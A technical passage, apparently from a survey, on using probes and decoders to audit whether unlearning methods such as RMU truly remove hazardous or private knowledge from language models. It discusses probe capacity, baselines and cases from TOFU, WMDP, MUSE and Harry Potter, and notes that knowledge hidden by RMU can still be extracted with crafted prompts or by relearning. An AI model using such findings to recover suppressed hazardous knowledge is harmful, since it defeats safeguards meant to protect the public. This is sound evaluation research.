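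The clues in TOFU's names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, can raise selectivity even with a careful split. Suppose a probe has to predict the region of birth for authors it wasn't trained on, and scores 70% on the unlearned model against 25% on the control. That is a selectivity of 45 points, and it clearly doesn't come from the probe memorising the answers. But if the same probe scores 68% on the task and 25% on the control with a model that was never trained on these authors, at most 2 of the 45 points can be leftover knowledge.

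## How powerful the probe should be

*Probe capacity* is how complex a mapping from activations to labels a probe can learn. A low-capacity probe may miss knowledge that remains in the model, while a high-capacity probe may learn the answers during its own training, even if the model no longer holds them. An auditor sets capacity through the probe's form, the width of its input, the number of labelled examples and the amount of regularisation.

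A probe's form makes the largest difference to its power. A multilayer perceptron passes the activations through one or more hidden layers, so unlike a linear classifier it can respond to nonlinear combinations of them. A generative decoder generates an answer token by token and needs a weight for each pair of activation and vocabulary token. The table gives rough probe sizes for a model with 4,096 activations per token. The first three rows assume questions with four options.

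| Probe | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear, on 16 summary directions of the activations | 68 |
| Linear, on all 4,096 activations | 16,388 |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 4.1 million |
| Generative decoder with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens | 131 million |

The smallest of these follows the design in Mehri and Schütze's *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026). They find the 16 directions along which the activations vary most, keep only each activation's position along those directions, and penalise large weights. They fixed the number of directions and the strength of the penalty in advance. They choose the layer by cross-validation inside the training data, so the test items never influence the choice. An auditor who tries 32 layers and reports the best test score gives the probe extra capacity that a count of its weights doesn't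 include.

### What a linear probe can fit

Even a plain linear probe is powerful when its input is wide. Put the activations for $n$ questions into a matrix $H$ with one row per question, and append a 1 to each row for the offset, which makes 4,097 columns. For option A, let $t$ be a list with a 1 for every question labelled A and a 0 for every other. The probe fits option A exactly if it has weights $w$ with

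$$H w = t,$$

which is $n$ equations in 4,097 unknowns. As long as $n$ is at most 4,097 and the points are in general position (no unlucky coincidences, such as three points on one line), a solution exists for every possible $t$. Repeating this for B, C and D gives a probe that picks the labelled letter every time.

Training on half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions gives a linear probe 637 equations to satisfy. That is few enough for the probe to reach 100% training accuracy whether the answers are real, shuffled or random. It could do the same with all 1,273 questions, so training accuracy is uninformative here.

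Because there are more unknowns than equations, the exact solutions for each option fill a space of $4{,}097 - 637 = 3{,}460$ dimensions. These solutions give the same outputs on the training questions but differ on others, and regularisation and stopping time determine which one the fitting procedure reaches. Two auditors with the same activations could therefore both report using "a linear probe" and get noticeably different held-out scores.

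Hewitt and Liang tested several ways of limiting their probes on part-of-speech tagging. Cutting the hidden layer of a perceptron from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the control task from 92.8% to 80.6%, and on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular method at the time, but a typical setting slightly raised control accuracy, to 93.4%. Training on fewer sentences worked for tagging but badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges, and no single setting suited both tasks.

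### Simple probes or the best probe

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. As an example of what can go wrong with other probes, they report that their perceptron often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe did this much less often. They suspect that the perceptron detected signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and then combined them itself, in which case the mistake is evidence about the probe and not about ELMo.

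Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this advice. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activations $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy, its remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for wrong beliefs. With four equally likely options, $H(T)$ is 2 bits. If one probe leaves 1.3 bits on new questions, the activations hold at least 0.7 bits about the answer. If a more complicated probe leaves 1.1 bits, they hold at least 0.9. The better probe gives the tighter bound, so complexity is no reason to avoid it.

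Their argument rests on the *data-processing inequality*, which states that for any function $c$,

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

Processing activations can lose information about the label but can't add any. A probe is a kind of processing, so any information about the label in its output must already have been in the activations. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" therefore argues that the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy.

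If we apply this argument to unlearning, a perfect probe can't distinguish an unlearned model from the original. Each WMDP question has one right answer, so the text of the question determines the answer. The activations are a function of the text, and different questions practically never produce identical activations. The activations therefore hold the full 2 bits of information about the answer in the original model, the unlearned model, a retrained model and a network with random weights, and a perfect probe would score 100% on all four. RMU would remove information in this sense only if it made the activations of different questions exactly equal.

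Pimentel and colleagues accept the equivalent conclusion for grammar, that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and none about the network. They suggest that researchers study how *easy* the information is to extract, though they don't offer a measure. Their experiments show why one is needed. In theory, BERT's activations, which reflect a word's context, contain at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed vector for the word does. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, the probes extracted 0.16 bits more from BERT than from the fixed vectors, but in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. The information was in BERT's activations, but the best probe they could train on about 38,000 Turkish words didn't find it.

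Which side of this dispute an auditor should take depends on which mistake is worse. An auditor more worried about a false pass, approving a model that still holds hazardous knowledge, should try the strongest probes available, because a chance-level score is more reassuring when the probe could have detected more. A high score from such a probe is hard to interpret alone. An auditor more worried about a false alarm, rejecting a method that did remove the knowledge, will prefer a small, selective probe, because its high scores are less likely to come from the probe's own learning. Its low scores, however, are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

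The "strongest" probe has to mean the one that is most accurate on held-out questions. With a few hundred training questions, a small regularised probe may well be more accurate than a perceptron with millions of weights.

A never-trained reference model eases the conflict because the probe's own learning raises its score on both models. Too much capacity can still hide a real difference if the probe scores close to the ceiling on both, and on CIFAR-10 the probe trained on fewer pictures showed the wider gap. An auditor can use only the original and reference models to find the capacity that separates them best, then apply that probe unchanged to the unlearned model.

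### Counting the labels and weights a probe needs

Final accuracy doesn't show how many labels, or how large a probe, were needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in the shortest possible message. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe assigns probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. Bob also needs the probe, so the *description length* includes the bits needed to convey it to him.

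Their *online code* never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree on its form, its training procedure and its random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ options. Both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

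$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Take 400 four-option questions and invented numbers:

| Questions sent | Probe on the original model | Probe on the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
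| First 100, no probe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Next 100, probe trained on 100 | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| Last 200, probe trained on 200 | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 400 bits | 600 bits |

Without a probe, the message would take 800 bits. The two probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 400 questions, but the 200-bit difference shows that the probe on the unlearned model needed more labels to get there.

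The *variational code* sends the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}\right].$$

Here $w$ stands for the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after fitting. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and it grows as fitting moves them away from $\alpha$ or specifies them more precisely. Memorising a random dictionary requires many precise weights, so it takes many bits.

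Voita and Titov repeated the random-tag control on ELMo with a perceptron. On the word representations below the contextual layers, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which makes selectivity negative. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. They also compared ELMo with a copy whose contextual layers had random weights, which is closer to what an auditor does with a reference model. On tagging, the probe scored 97.8% on the first trained layer and 95.7% on the random one, while the random layer's code was 1.5 times as long. An auditor still needs a reference model before interpreting either code length or accuracy as leftover knowledge.

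Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the probe into the definition of information. They start from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. Each family must be able to ignore its input. The information that $X$ gives this observer about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

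This quantity is how much the best predictor in the family improves when given $X$. If the family contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a model encodes a yes/no answer in two activations. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the answer is "yes" when the signs match. The best linear classifier gives each answer 50% probability on every question, so the activations hold 0 bits for linear probes. A perceptron with one hidden layer can compare the signs and get every answer right, so the activations hold 1 bit for that probe. Ordinary mutual information is 1 bit whichever probe is used. Stating the probe family settles much of the dispute, because both sides can accept that the activations hold 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for small perceptrons.

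The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, from which an observer with limited computing power can learn almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. Decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes much more of it usable. Similarly, a later layer of a model can hold more linearly readable information than an earlier one, and an unlearning method can lower the linear score by scrambling the activations without removing any information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also distinguishes total information from linearly usable information. "Usable" here means usable by a probe in the chosen family, which doesn't establish whether the model's own later layers use the information.

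Estimating the measure from data brings back the problem of the 4,097 unknowns. An auditor who computed it on the same 637 questions used to fit an unregularised linear probe would get the full 2 bits even for shuffled labels. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, with one term that grows with the richness of the family and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For 637 questions and a probe that never assigns an option a probability below 1%, the second term alone is about 1.3 bits at 90% confidence. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that on a benchmark of this size.

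### A decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, chose the largest kind of probe in the table of sizes. They froze each unlearned model and, for every layer, trained a new output layer to generate the forget-set answers from that layer's activations. Training began from the model's own output layer and minimised, on average over the questions,

$$\sum_t \log \frac{1}{P_\ell\left(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\right)},$$

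where $q$ is the question, $a_t$ the next token of the answer, $a_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $h_\ell$ the activations at layer $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ the probability that the new decoder assigns. They trained on 80% of the forget set and scored the decoder on the remaining 20%. They call the decoder lightweight, but for a model of seven billion parameters it has about 8,000 times as many weights as a four-way linear probe.

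They generate text because a model can fail a multiple-choice question just by misranking four letters at one position, even though the fact is still readable in its activations. Open answers also prevent the decoder from ruling out implausible options.

| Benchmark | Forget set | How they scored answers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 answers about 20 invented authors | Whether the generated answer implies the true one | Almost every method left more readable in hidden layers than in its outputs |
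| MUSE-News | 100 news passages and 100 questions about news | Word overlap with the true text | Decoders recovered passages that the models no longer recited; on the questions, the final layers beat the outputs for every existing method |
| WMDP biology | The multiple-choice questions, rewritten as open ones | Grades from another language model | RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (31.2%) but leaked more than methods that had scored above 41% |

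The last row contradicts the WMDP work, whose linear probe found almost nothing after RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues infer that linear probes can miss information that remains. They also prove that a model can hold any amount of information along a direction its output layer ignores, so that none of it reaches the outputs. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and it would apply equally to a model that had never seen the forget set.

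They do not report results for the same decoder on a retrained model or any other model that never trained on the forget set. They compare the decoder with the unlearned model's own output, which favours the decoder because it was trained on 80% of the forget set's answers. The decoder can therefore be expected to score somewhat higher than the output even after perfect unlearning, but nobody knows how much higher.

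The gap is most serious for TOFU. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a split by question and mention no step to keep each author's questions on one side of it. A random split would put about 16 of each author's 20 answers into the training part, so the decoder could learn the authors' attributes from its own training data. Using a retain model as a reference would have taken little compute, since TOFU's retain models need only a short fine-tuning run.

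The judge gives partial credit on WMDP, so a model that knows only ordinary biology would earn some points without any hazardous knowledge. The MUSE passages are better evidence, because a decoder can't learn the wording of one news article from 80 others, though common words still produce some overlap. On a MUSE question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while the decoders at layer 28 all gave the correct year, 2005. That is persuasive for this one fact, but the example was picked for display.

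Comparisons between unlearning methods are more reliable, since the methods were all tested with the same decoder. One exception is PARS, proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, which trains the model to defeat such decoders. On MUSE it trained against decoders at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30. In the stag-party example, the decoder on the PARS model produced nonsense at layer 28, which is what PARS trains for. A different kind of probe, or one at a layer PARS didn't target, would be a fairer test.

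### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

A weak probe can lead to the opposite mistake. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what the models had read. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. In the basic version, every person had one biography with the six facts in a fixed order. The models memorised these texts nearly perfectly.

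They then froze a model and fitted a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to predict each fact at various points in the biography. They also allowed a small trainable change to the word embeddings, so they call the probe nearly linear. Right after the person's name, the probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, against 1.5% for always guessing the most common one. Accuracy stayed at that level through the birth date, university and major, then jumped to almost 100% immediately before the employer's name. The model had stored the employer as what follows this particular text, without attaching it to the person.

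An auditor who probed at the name would conclude that the model didn't know where anyone worked. A stronger probe at the same place might not have helped. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models on questions about half of the people, in some runs adjusting every weight, and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%, even though the model could recite all the biographies. When they gave each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%, and the probe could read all six facts from the name onwards.

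The text before the probed token can matter more than the probe's capacity. An audit should therefore include prompts that resemble the original documents as well as questions. Running the same probe on the original model would also help auditors avoid mistaking a poor choice of prompt for successful unlearning, because the probe would fail there too.

Internet text repeats most well-known facts in many forms, which should make them easier to read than the single biographies, though some are still easier to read than others. Mehri and Schütze tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as the continent of a place. They measured how well each model recalled a relation and how well their 16-direction probe could read it from the last token of the place's name. They then replaced the answers with arbitrary words (Europe became "crab", Asia "zebra"), fine-tuned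 the model on some places and tested it on the rest. A model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris can correctly answer "crab" for Munich only by using what it knows about continents.

Linear readability before fine-tuning correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the places occur in training text. So a model can recall some relations well even when a small linear probe reads them poorly, and an auditor relying on that probe would wrongly count them as absent. The low score is still somewhat informative, because the model is also less able to build on such facts when it learns something new.

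### Where a probe becomes relearning

The more parameters a probe trains, the more it resembles *relearning*, in which an auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns. The mutual-information estimator for image classifiers trains a fresh copy of all the layers above the one it probes. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe adjusts about 100,000 numbers in the model's word embeddings.

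One natural limit is to keep the audited model's weights fixed. The unlearned model alone then produces the activations, so further training can't have put the knowledge into them. But the probe can still learn the answers itself, because a decoder with 131 million weights has plenty of room to store a few hundred of them. The test questions must therefore also have answers that the training questions don't supply or imply.

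Relearning easily fails that second condition. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then tested them on the forget set. On the MUSE articles, the original model scored 56.3 for verbatim recall. SimNPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as bad ones, cut the score to 13.9, and relearning raised it to 78.9. Recovered memory can't explain the part of the score above 56.3, so the 75 steps must have taught the model some of the text. Running the same 75 steps on a model that had never seen the articles would show how much of the rest also came from the fine-tuning.

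## Answers a probe infers from related knowledge

An unlearning method can remove a fact completely and still leave related information that predicts it. The probe then learns the connection from its training labels and correctly answers questions about facts the model no longer contains. Freezing the model's weights and testing on held-out questions do not prevent this, because the connection is a real pattern that also holds for new questions.

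Let $Y$ be the forgotten answer and $R$ everything else that the model represents about the question. For any value $r$, the best guess is the answer that most often goes with it. A probe on a model without the fact can therefore reach an accuracy of

$$A_{\text{inferred}} = \sum_{r} P(R = r)\, \max_{y} P(Y = y \mid R = r).$$

Here is an invented example. A developer removes the birthplaces of several hundred people from a model. The people come in equal numbers from Egypt, Japan, Brazil and Norway. The model can still tell whether a name is Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese or Norwegian, because that belongs to its general grasp of language. Of the people with Arabic names, 70% come from Egypt and 10% from each of the other countries, and the other names follow the same pattern. The formula gives

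$$A_{\text{inferred}} = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0.70 = 0.70.$$

A training set of 100 of these people includes about 25 names of each kind, which is enough for a probe to learn the pattern. The probe scores about 70% on the others, 45 points above chance, although the model no longer stores any of the birthplaces.

Suppose the method missed a share $s$ of the birthplaces. The probe reads those and infers the rest with 70% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is $s + (1 - s) \cdot 0.70$. A score of 79% means that $s = 0.3$. An auditor who used 25% as the baseline would solve $s + (1 - s) \cdot 0.25 = 0.79$ and conclude that 72% of the birthplaces were still in the model.

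### Where the clues come from

The language of a person's name makes some birthplaces more likely but doesn't determine any of them. The model only needs to represent the language, because the probe can learn from its labels which birthplaces tend to go with it.

Other answers follow from facts that the model was meant to keep. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) includes a question about the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model could lose this date and still know that he succeeded Franco as head of state and that Franco died in 1975. A linear probe is badly suited to combining two facts, so the model would have to deduce the date in its own layers for the probe to read it. Deduction alone can bring accuracy up to 100%, in which case probing can't show whether the model stored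 the date or deduced it.

Clues in the question and its options, such as which option is longest in WMDP's biology questions, don't depend on the audited model. A classifier that reads only the text can measure how well these clues predict the answer. Controlling for correlated attributes and deducible facts requires a model that has the related knowledge but never learned the target.

### The question-only baseline

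The *question-only baseline* is the accuracy of a classifier that takes the text of the questions and options as input, but no activations of the audited model. An auditor can measure it as follows.

1. Take the same training questions, test questions and labels as for the probe.
2. Turn the text into numbers without using the audited model. Counts of words and of three-letter sequences are a good start, together with each option's length and the number of words it shares with the question.
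3. Fit a regularised classifier and choose the strength of the regularisation on the training questions only.
4. Repeat with the options alone, to see how much the question contributes.
5. Compare the result with the probe's accuracy on the same test questions.

If the probe doesn't beat this baseline, its accuracy is no evidence that the model contributes anything. A probe can also beat the baseline when the model no longer has the unlearned facts. In the birthplace example, a text classifier has to learn from 100 names which letter sequences are typical of Arabic or Norwegian, and many test names will contain sequences it hasn't seen. It might reach 45% accuracy while a probe on the activations reaches 70%, because the model was trained on a huge number of names. The 25-point difference would then come from the model's general knowledge of names, which it was supposed to keep.

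A stronger text classifier, such as one built on another pretrained language model, would narrow this difference. But that model may have learned the forgotten facts in its own training, which would make the baseline too high. It's therefore best to report results for the simple classifier, and to add the stronger one only for facts that can't have been in the second model's training data.

### Trivia about Harry Potter

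An early audit shows how much a probe's result depends on the wrong answers. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on text with the series' names and terms replaced by generic content. Their familiarity score, based on GPT-4's grading of how the model continued passages, fell by 77%. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this "Who's Harry Potter" model in several other ways, including with probes.

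GPT-4 wrote 1,239 trivia questions. Each question had one right answer and two wrong ones, an easy one and a hard one that was more plausible and closer to the books. The model saw the right answer and one wrong answer in random order, so chance accuracy was 50%. One linear probe per layer was trained on the activations at the last token, for both the unlearned model and Llama-2.

They also fitted unsupervised probes with Contrast-Consistent Search, a 2022 method that needs no labels for training. It takes two versions of each question, which assert opposite answers, and looks for a direction in the activations that gives them probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a small

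$$\left(p_1 + p_2 - 1\right)^2 + \min(p_1, p_2)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes them away from an even split. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "correct", so Lynch and colleagues used the training labels for that alone. An unsupervised probe therefore can't learn from the training labels that an Arabic name suggests Egypt, but it can still find a direction for how plausible an answer sounds, if the model represents that.

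| Questions | Supervised probes | Unsupervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy wrong answers | Similar accuracy on both models, well above Llama-2's own answers | Similar accuracy on both models, above Llama-2's own answers; less stable across layers on the unlearned model |
| Hard wrong answers | A small gap in Llama-2's favour; both above Llama-2's own answers | Barely as accurate as each model's own answers; inconsistent across layers |

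Lynch and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model represents the knowledge comparably to the original, but they didn't probe a model that had never read the books. Without that comparison, the easy questions support only the claim that unlearning barely changed what a probe uses to answer them. That might be knowledge of the books or a sense of which answer fits a story about a school for wizards. If it's only that sense of fit, the probe would have done equally well on both models even after perfect unlearning.

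It is also odd that the supervised probes beat Llama-2's own answers. Lynch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model holds knowledge it doesn't use when answering. But the probes also had labelled examples of GPT-4's wrong answers, and may have learned to recognize them. A question-only baseline would have shown how much this contributed to the probes' accuracy.

The hard questions are more informative because general knowledge of fantasy stories helps less with them, and the gap suggests that the unlearning removed something a probe can read. Without the score of a model that never read the books, we can't tell whether it removed a tenth of the readable knowledge or most of it. An auditor could at least estimate how guessable such questions are by having GPT-4 write trivia in the same way about a fantasy novel published after Llama-2's training, then fitting the same probe to Llama-2's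 activations on those questions.

The study's best evidence that the knowledge survived comes from short written answers, not from the probes. When Lynch and colleagues asked the trivia questions without answer options, the unlearned model did better than Llama-2. A model with only a general sense of the genre could rarely name the right character or spell.

### Deprecated and current code

*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) raises the same question about code models, which developers want to stop suggesting functions that software libraries have retired. The paper applies four unlearning methods to code models of about seven billion parameters. It reports that linear probes separate deprecated from current usage at every stage of unlearning about as well as in the base model, and concludes that the methods suppress the old code without erasing the underlying representation.

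The base model's score is a ceiling, because that model learned both the old and the new usage. The relevant baseline is a model that never learned the old usage, and its score depends on what the probe reads. In pandas, a Python library for data tables, programmers once added rows with `df.append` and now use `pd.concat`. If the input text already contains one of these calls, a probe could learn from a few labelled examples that "append" goes with "deprecated", as could a word-count classifier. Equal accuracy before and after unlearning would then show only that the model still distinguishes two strings. If the probe instead reads the activations just before the call, where the model has to choose between the two, high accuracy would be much better evidence that the model still knows the old usage.

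The paper also found that a small amount of further training brought the deprecated calls back in two model families and for two libraries. This evidence is about behaviour and doesn't have the spelling problem, but like any relearning result, it needs a comparison with a model that never learned the calls.

### Probes use related features even when the fact is there

Even when a probe can read the birthplace itself, it will often use the name's language too, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They consider activations with two separate parts. One part, $z_p$, depends on the concept that the probe should detect, and is enough for a linear classifier to label every training example correctly. The other, $z_m$, serves a different task whose labels correlate with the concept. They assume that training finds the boundary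 with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from its nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches this boundary if training continues long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate.

Small numbers show why the probe uses $z_m$ anyway. Let each part be a single number. Half of the "yes" examples have $z_p = 1$ and $z_m = 1$, the other half have $z_p = 3$ and $z_m = -1$, and the "no" examples are the same with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only $z_p$ labels everything correctly, with the nearest examples at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that gives both parts equal weight puts the two kinds of "yes" example at distances of

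$$\frac{1 + 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41.$$

Training selects the probe that uses $z_m$ because that probe has a wider margin. The margin is wider because $z_m$ has the right sign for the examples that were closest to the boundary, even though it has the wrong sign for half of the examples and does not improve accuracy.

A probe on the original model can therefore use the name's language along with the stored birthplace, and the language remains after successful unlearning. Kumar and colleagues saw an equivalent effect in a classifier trained to say whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first. The concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nobody". They trained the classifier against an opponent that tried to detect negation, and varied the share $\kappa$ of examples on which the two labels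 agree. The opponent's accuracy stayed above 50%, and the level it settled at rose with $\kappa$.

As Kumar and colleagues point out, this would happen even if the removal had worked perfectly, because features for contradiction predict negation in a share $\kappa$ of the cases. But an accuracy of $\kappa$ doesn't prove that the removal worked. The birthplace example shows how the same score can arise in different ways:

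| What the activations hold | All people | Names that fit the birthplace (70%) | Names that mislead (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every birthplace | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No birthplaces, but the language of each name | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% of the birthplaces, no languages | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% of the birthplaces, and the languages | 79% | 100% | 30% |

An unlearning method that erased the languages but kept most of the birthplaces would match the expected 70% overall, but the results for people with misleading names would reveal the remaining birthplaces. Kumar and colleagues recommend a similar test, which measures accuracy on the minority of examples where the usual correlation breaks and compares it with the accuracy of a classifier trained so that the correlated attribute can't help. The test needs a label for the related attribute, and the minority can be very small. If 30% of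 TOFU's 20 forgotten authors had misleading names, the test would cover six people.

Kumar and colleagues also warn against pushing a probe down to chance. A common way to remove a concept is to fit a linear probe, delete the direction it uses from the activations, and repeat. They applied this to classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should not have changed their accuracy. On the sentence pairs, accuracy on the main task fell to chance whenever the main-task and concept labels were correlated at all. A developer who wants a probe to score 25% on the forgotten birthplaces would likewise have to destroy the model's ability to tell Arabic names from Norwegian ones.

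### Wrong options that are equally plausible

If every option fits what the model still knows, a probe can't use related knowledge to choose between them. For a person with an Arabic name, the options could be Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Iraq. The four years offered for Juan Carlos also work this way, because a general sense of 20th-century history isn't enough to tell 1973 from 1975.

The options also need to be balanced across the benchmark. If Morocco appears only as a wrong option, the probe will learn to avoid it. Each option should be correct in about the same fraction of its appearances, both overall and among people with similar names.

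An auditor can match the options only on attributes they think of, and close options don't prevent deduction. A model that knows Franco died in 1975 can infer the answer whichever other years are offered. Harder options may also lower the original model's score. If its probe accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the gap between its score and chance shrinks, and the audit needs more questions to detect a difference.

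### Training and test facts that don't inform each other

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the initial training, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the answer to a question. The method has removed the answer from the weights if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

so that the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from randomness in training, if the answer had been different. They restrict this to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Knowing roughly what the World Health Organization is tells you that it wasn't founded a million years ago, but not whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

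They then choose facts that can't be inferred from each other or from the rest of the training data, and divide them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. Their attack, *retraining on T*, fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$. If the facts are independent, the model can't have learned the answers in $V$ from this fine-tuning, so any answers it recovers must already have been in the weights.

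Training on $T$ must not raise accuracy on $V$ in a model that has learned neither, and an auditor can check this. Deeb and Roger did so with invented names and random birth years. Their best accuracy with a model that had never seen these birthdays was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. They tried several learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes over the data, and kept the best results. This selection is enough to explain a few points of the difference.

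The other sets cover facts learned in pretraining, namely the years of major events, categories of the MMLU benchmark, and a filtered version of WMDP. No model lacking these facts was available for the same check, so the independence of the questions depends on how Deeb and Roger chose them. On these sets, the attack restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, for every unlearning method they tried that did little damage to other knowledge. Some of that may be guesswork about dates and topics. The percentage also counts lucky guesses as recovery, because it is a ratio of accuracies with no correction for chance. If the original model scored 80%, random guessing would count as 31% recovery.

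The invented birthdays are harder to guess and gave a different result. The ratio was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, which is about the level of guessing. In an earlier version of this experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. Removing the duplicates changed the result. The repeated names can't simply have given away the answers, since their birthdays differed. Deeb and Roger don't explain the change, but it shows how sensitive such a test is to small flaws in the split.

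#### Splitting the questions for a probe

The same split works for a probe, which trains on the activations for $T$ and is scored on those for $V$. Probes usually use a random split, which on WMDP can put nearly identical questions on both sides. For example, two cybersecurity questions ask what "grunts" are in the context of Covenant, a hacking tool. A probe trained on one may get the other right without relying on what the model remembers. This is a concern for the linear probe in the original WMDP work and for the decoders of Reisizadeh and colleagues.

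To build their filtered version, Deeb and Roger used keywords to find questions that follow a template and test a skill, such as predicting a program's output. They also used a text-embedding model to compare the questions and the answers, and removed those that were too similar. Of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, 785 remained, which is only 157 for each of the five parts. Because the filter was deliberately aggressive, most of the questions it removed weren't real duplicates, so the figures overstate the overlap in WMDP.

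Independent facts are hard to find for many subjects, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover abilities. Programming, for example, can't be divided into halves that don't inform each other. A low score may also not mean the knowledge is gone, because training on some hidden facts might not bring back the others. In one test, Deeb and Roger made a model hide some people's birthdays but not others', and training on some of the hidden ones still brought accuracy on the rest from 35% back to 83%. A linear probe can't alter the model in this way, and they note that such probes score low on RMU models even though attackers can still extract the knowledge with crafted prompts.

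### Fitting the probe only on retained content

A probe can't learn links from forget-set labels it never sees. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree, starting from one of 24 symbols and replacing every symbol with a pair at each of four levels, which gives 16 tokens. In the main experiments, each symbol had six possible pairs at every level, drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six pairs, and they call the other three the deleted rules.

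Their linear probe reads the activations after the tokens that one symbol expanded into and predicts the symbol.

1. Fit the probe on 4,096 sequences that use only kept rules.
2. In 4,096 other sequences, replace the rule at the probed symbol with a deleted rule for the same symbol.
3. Score the probe on these altered sequences. Chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%.
4. Repeat at the input and after each layer, and report the best score.

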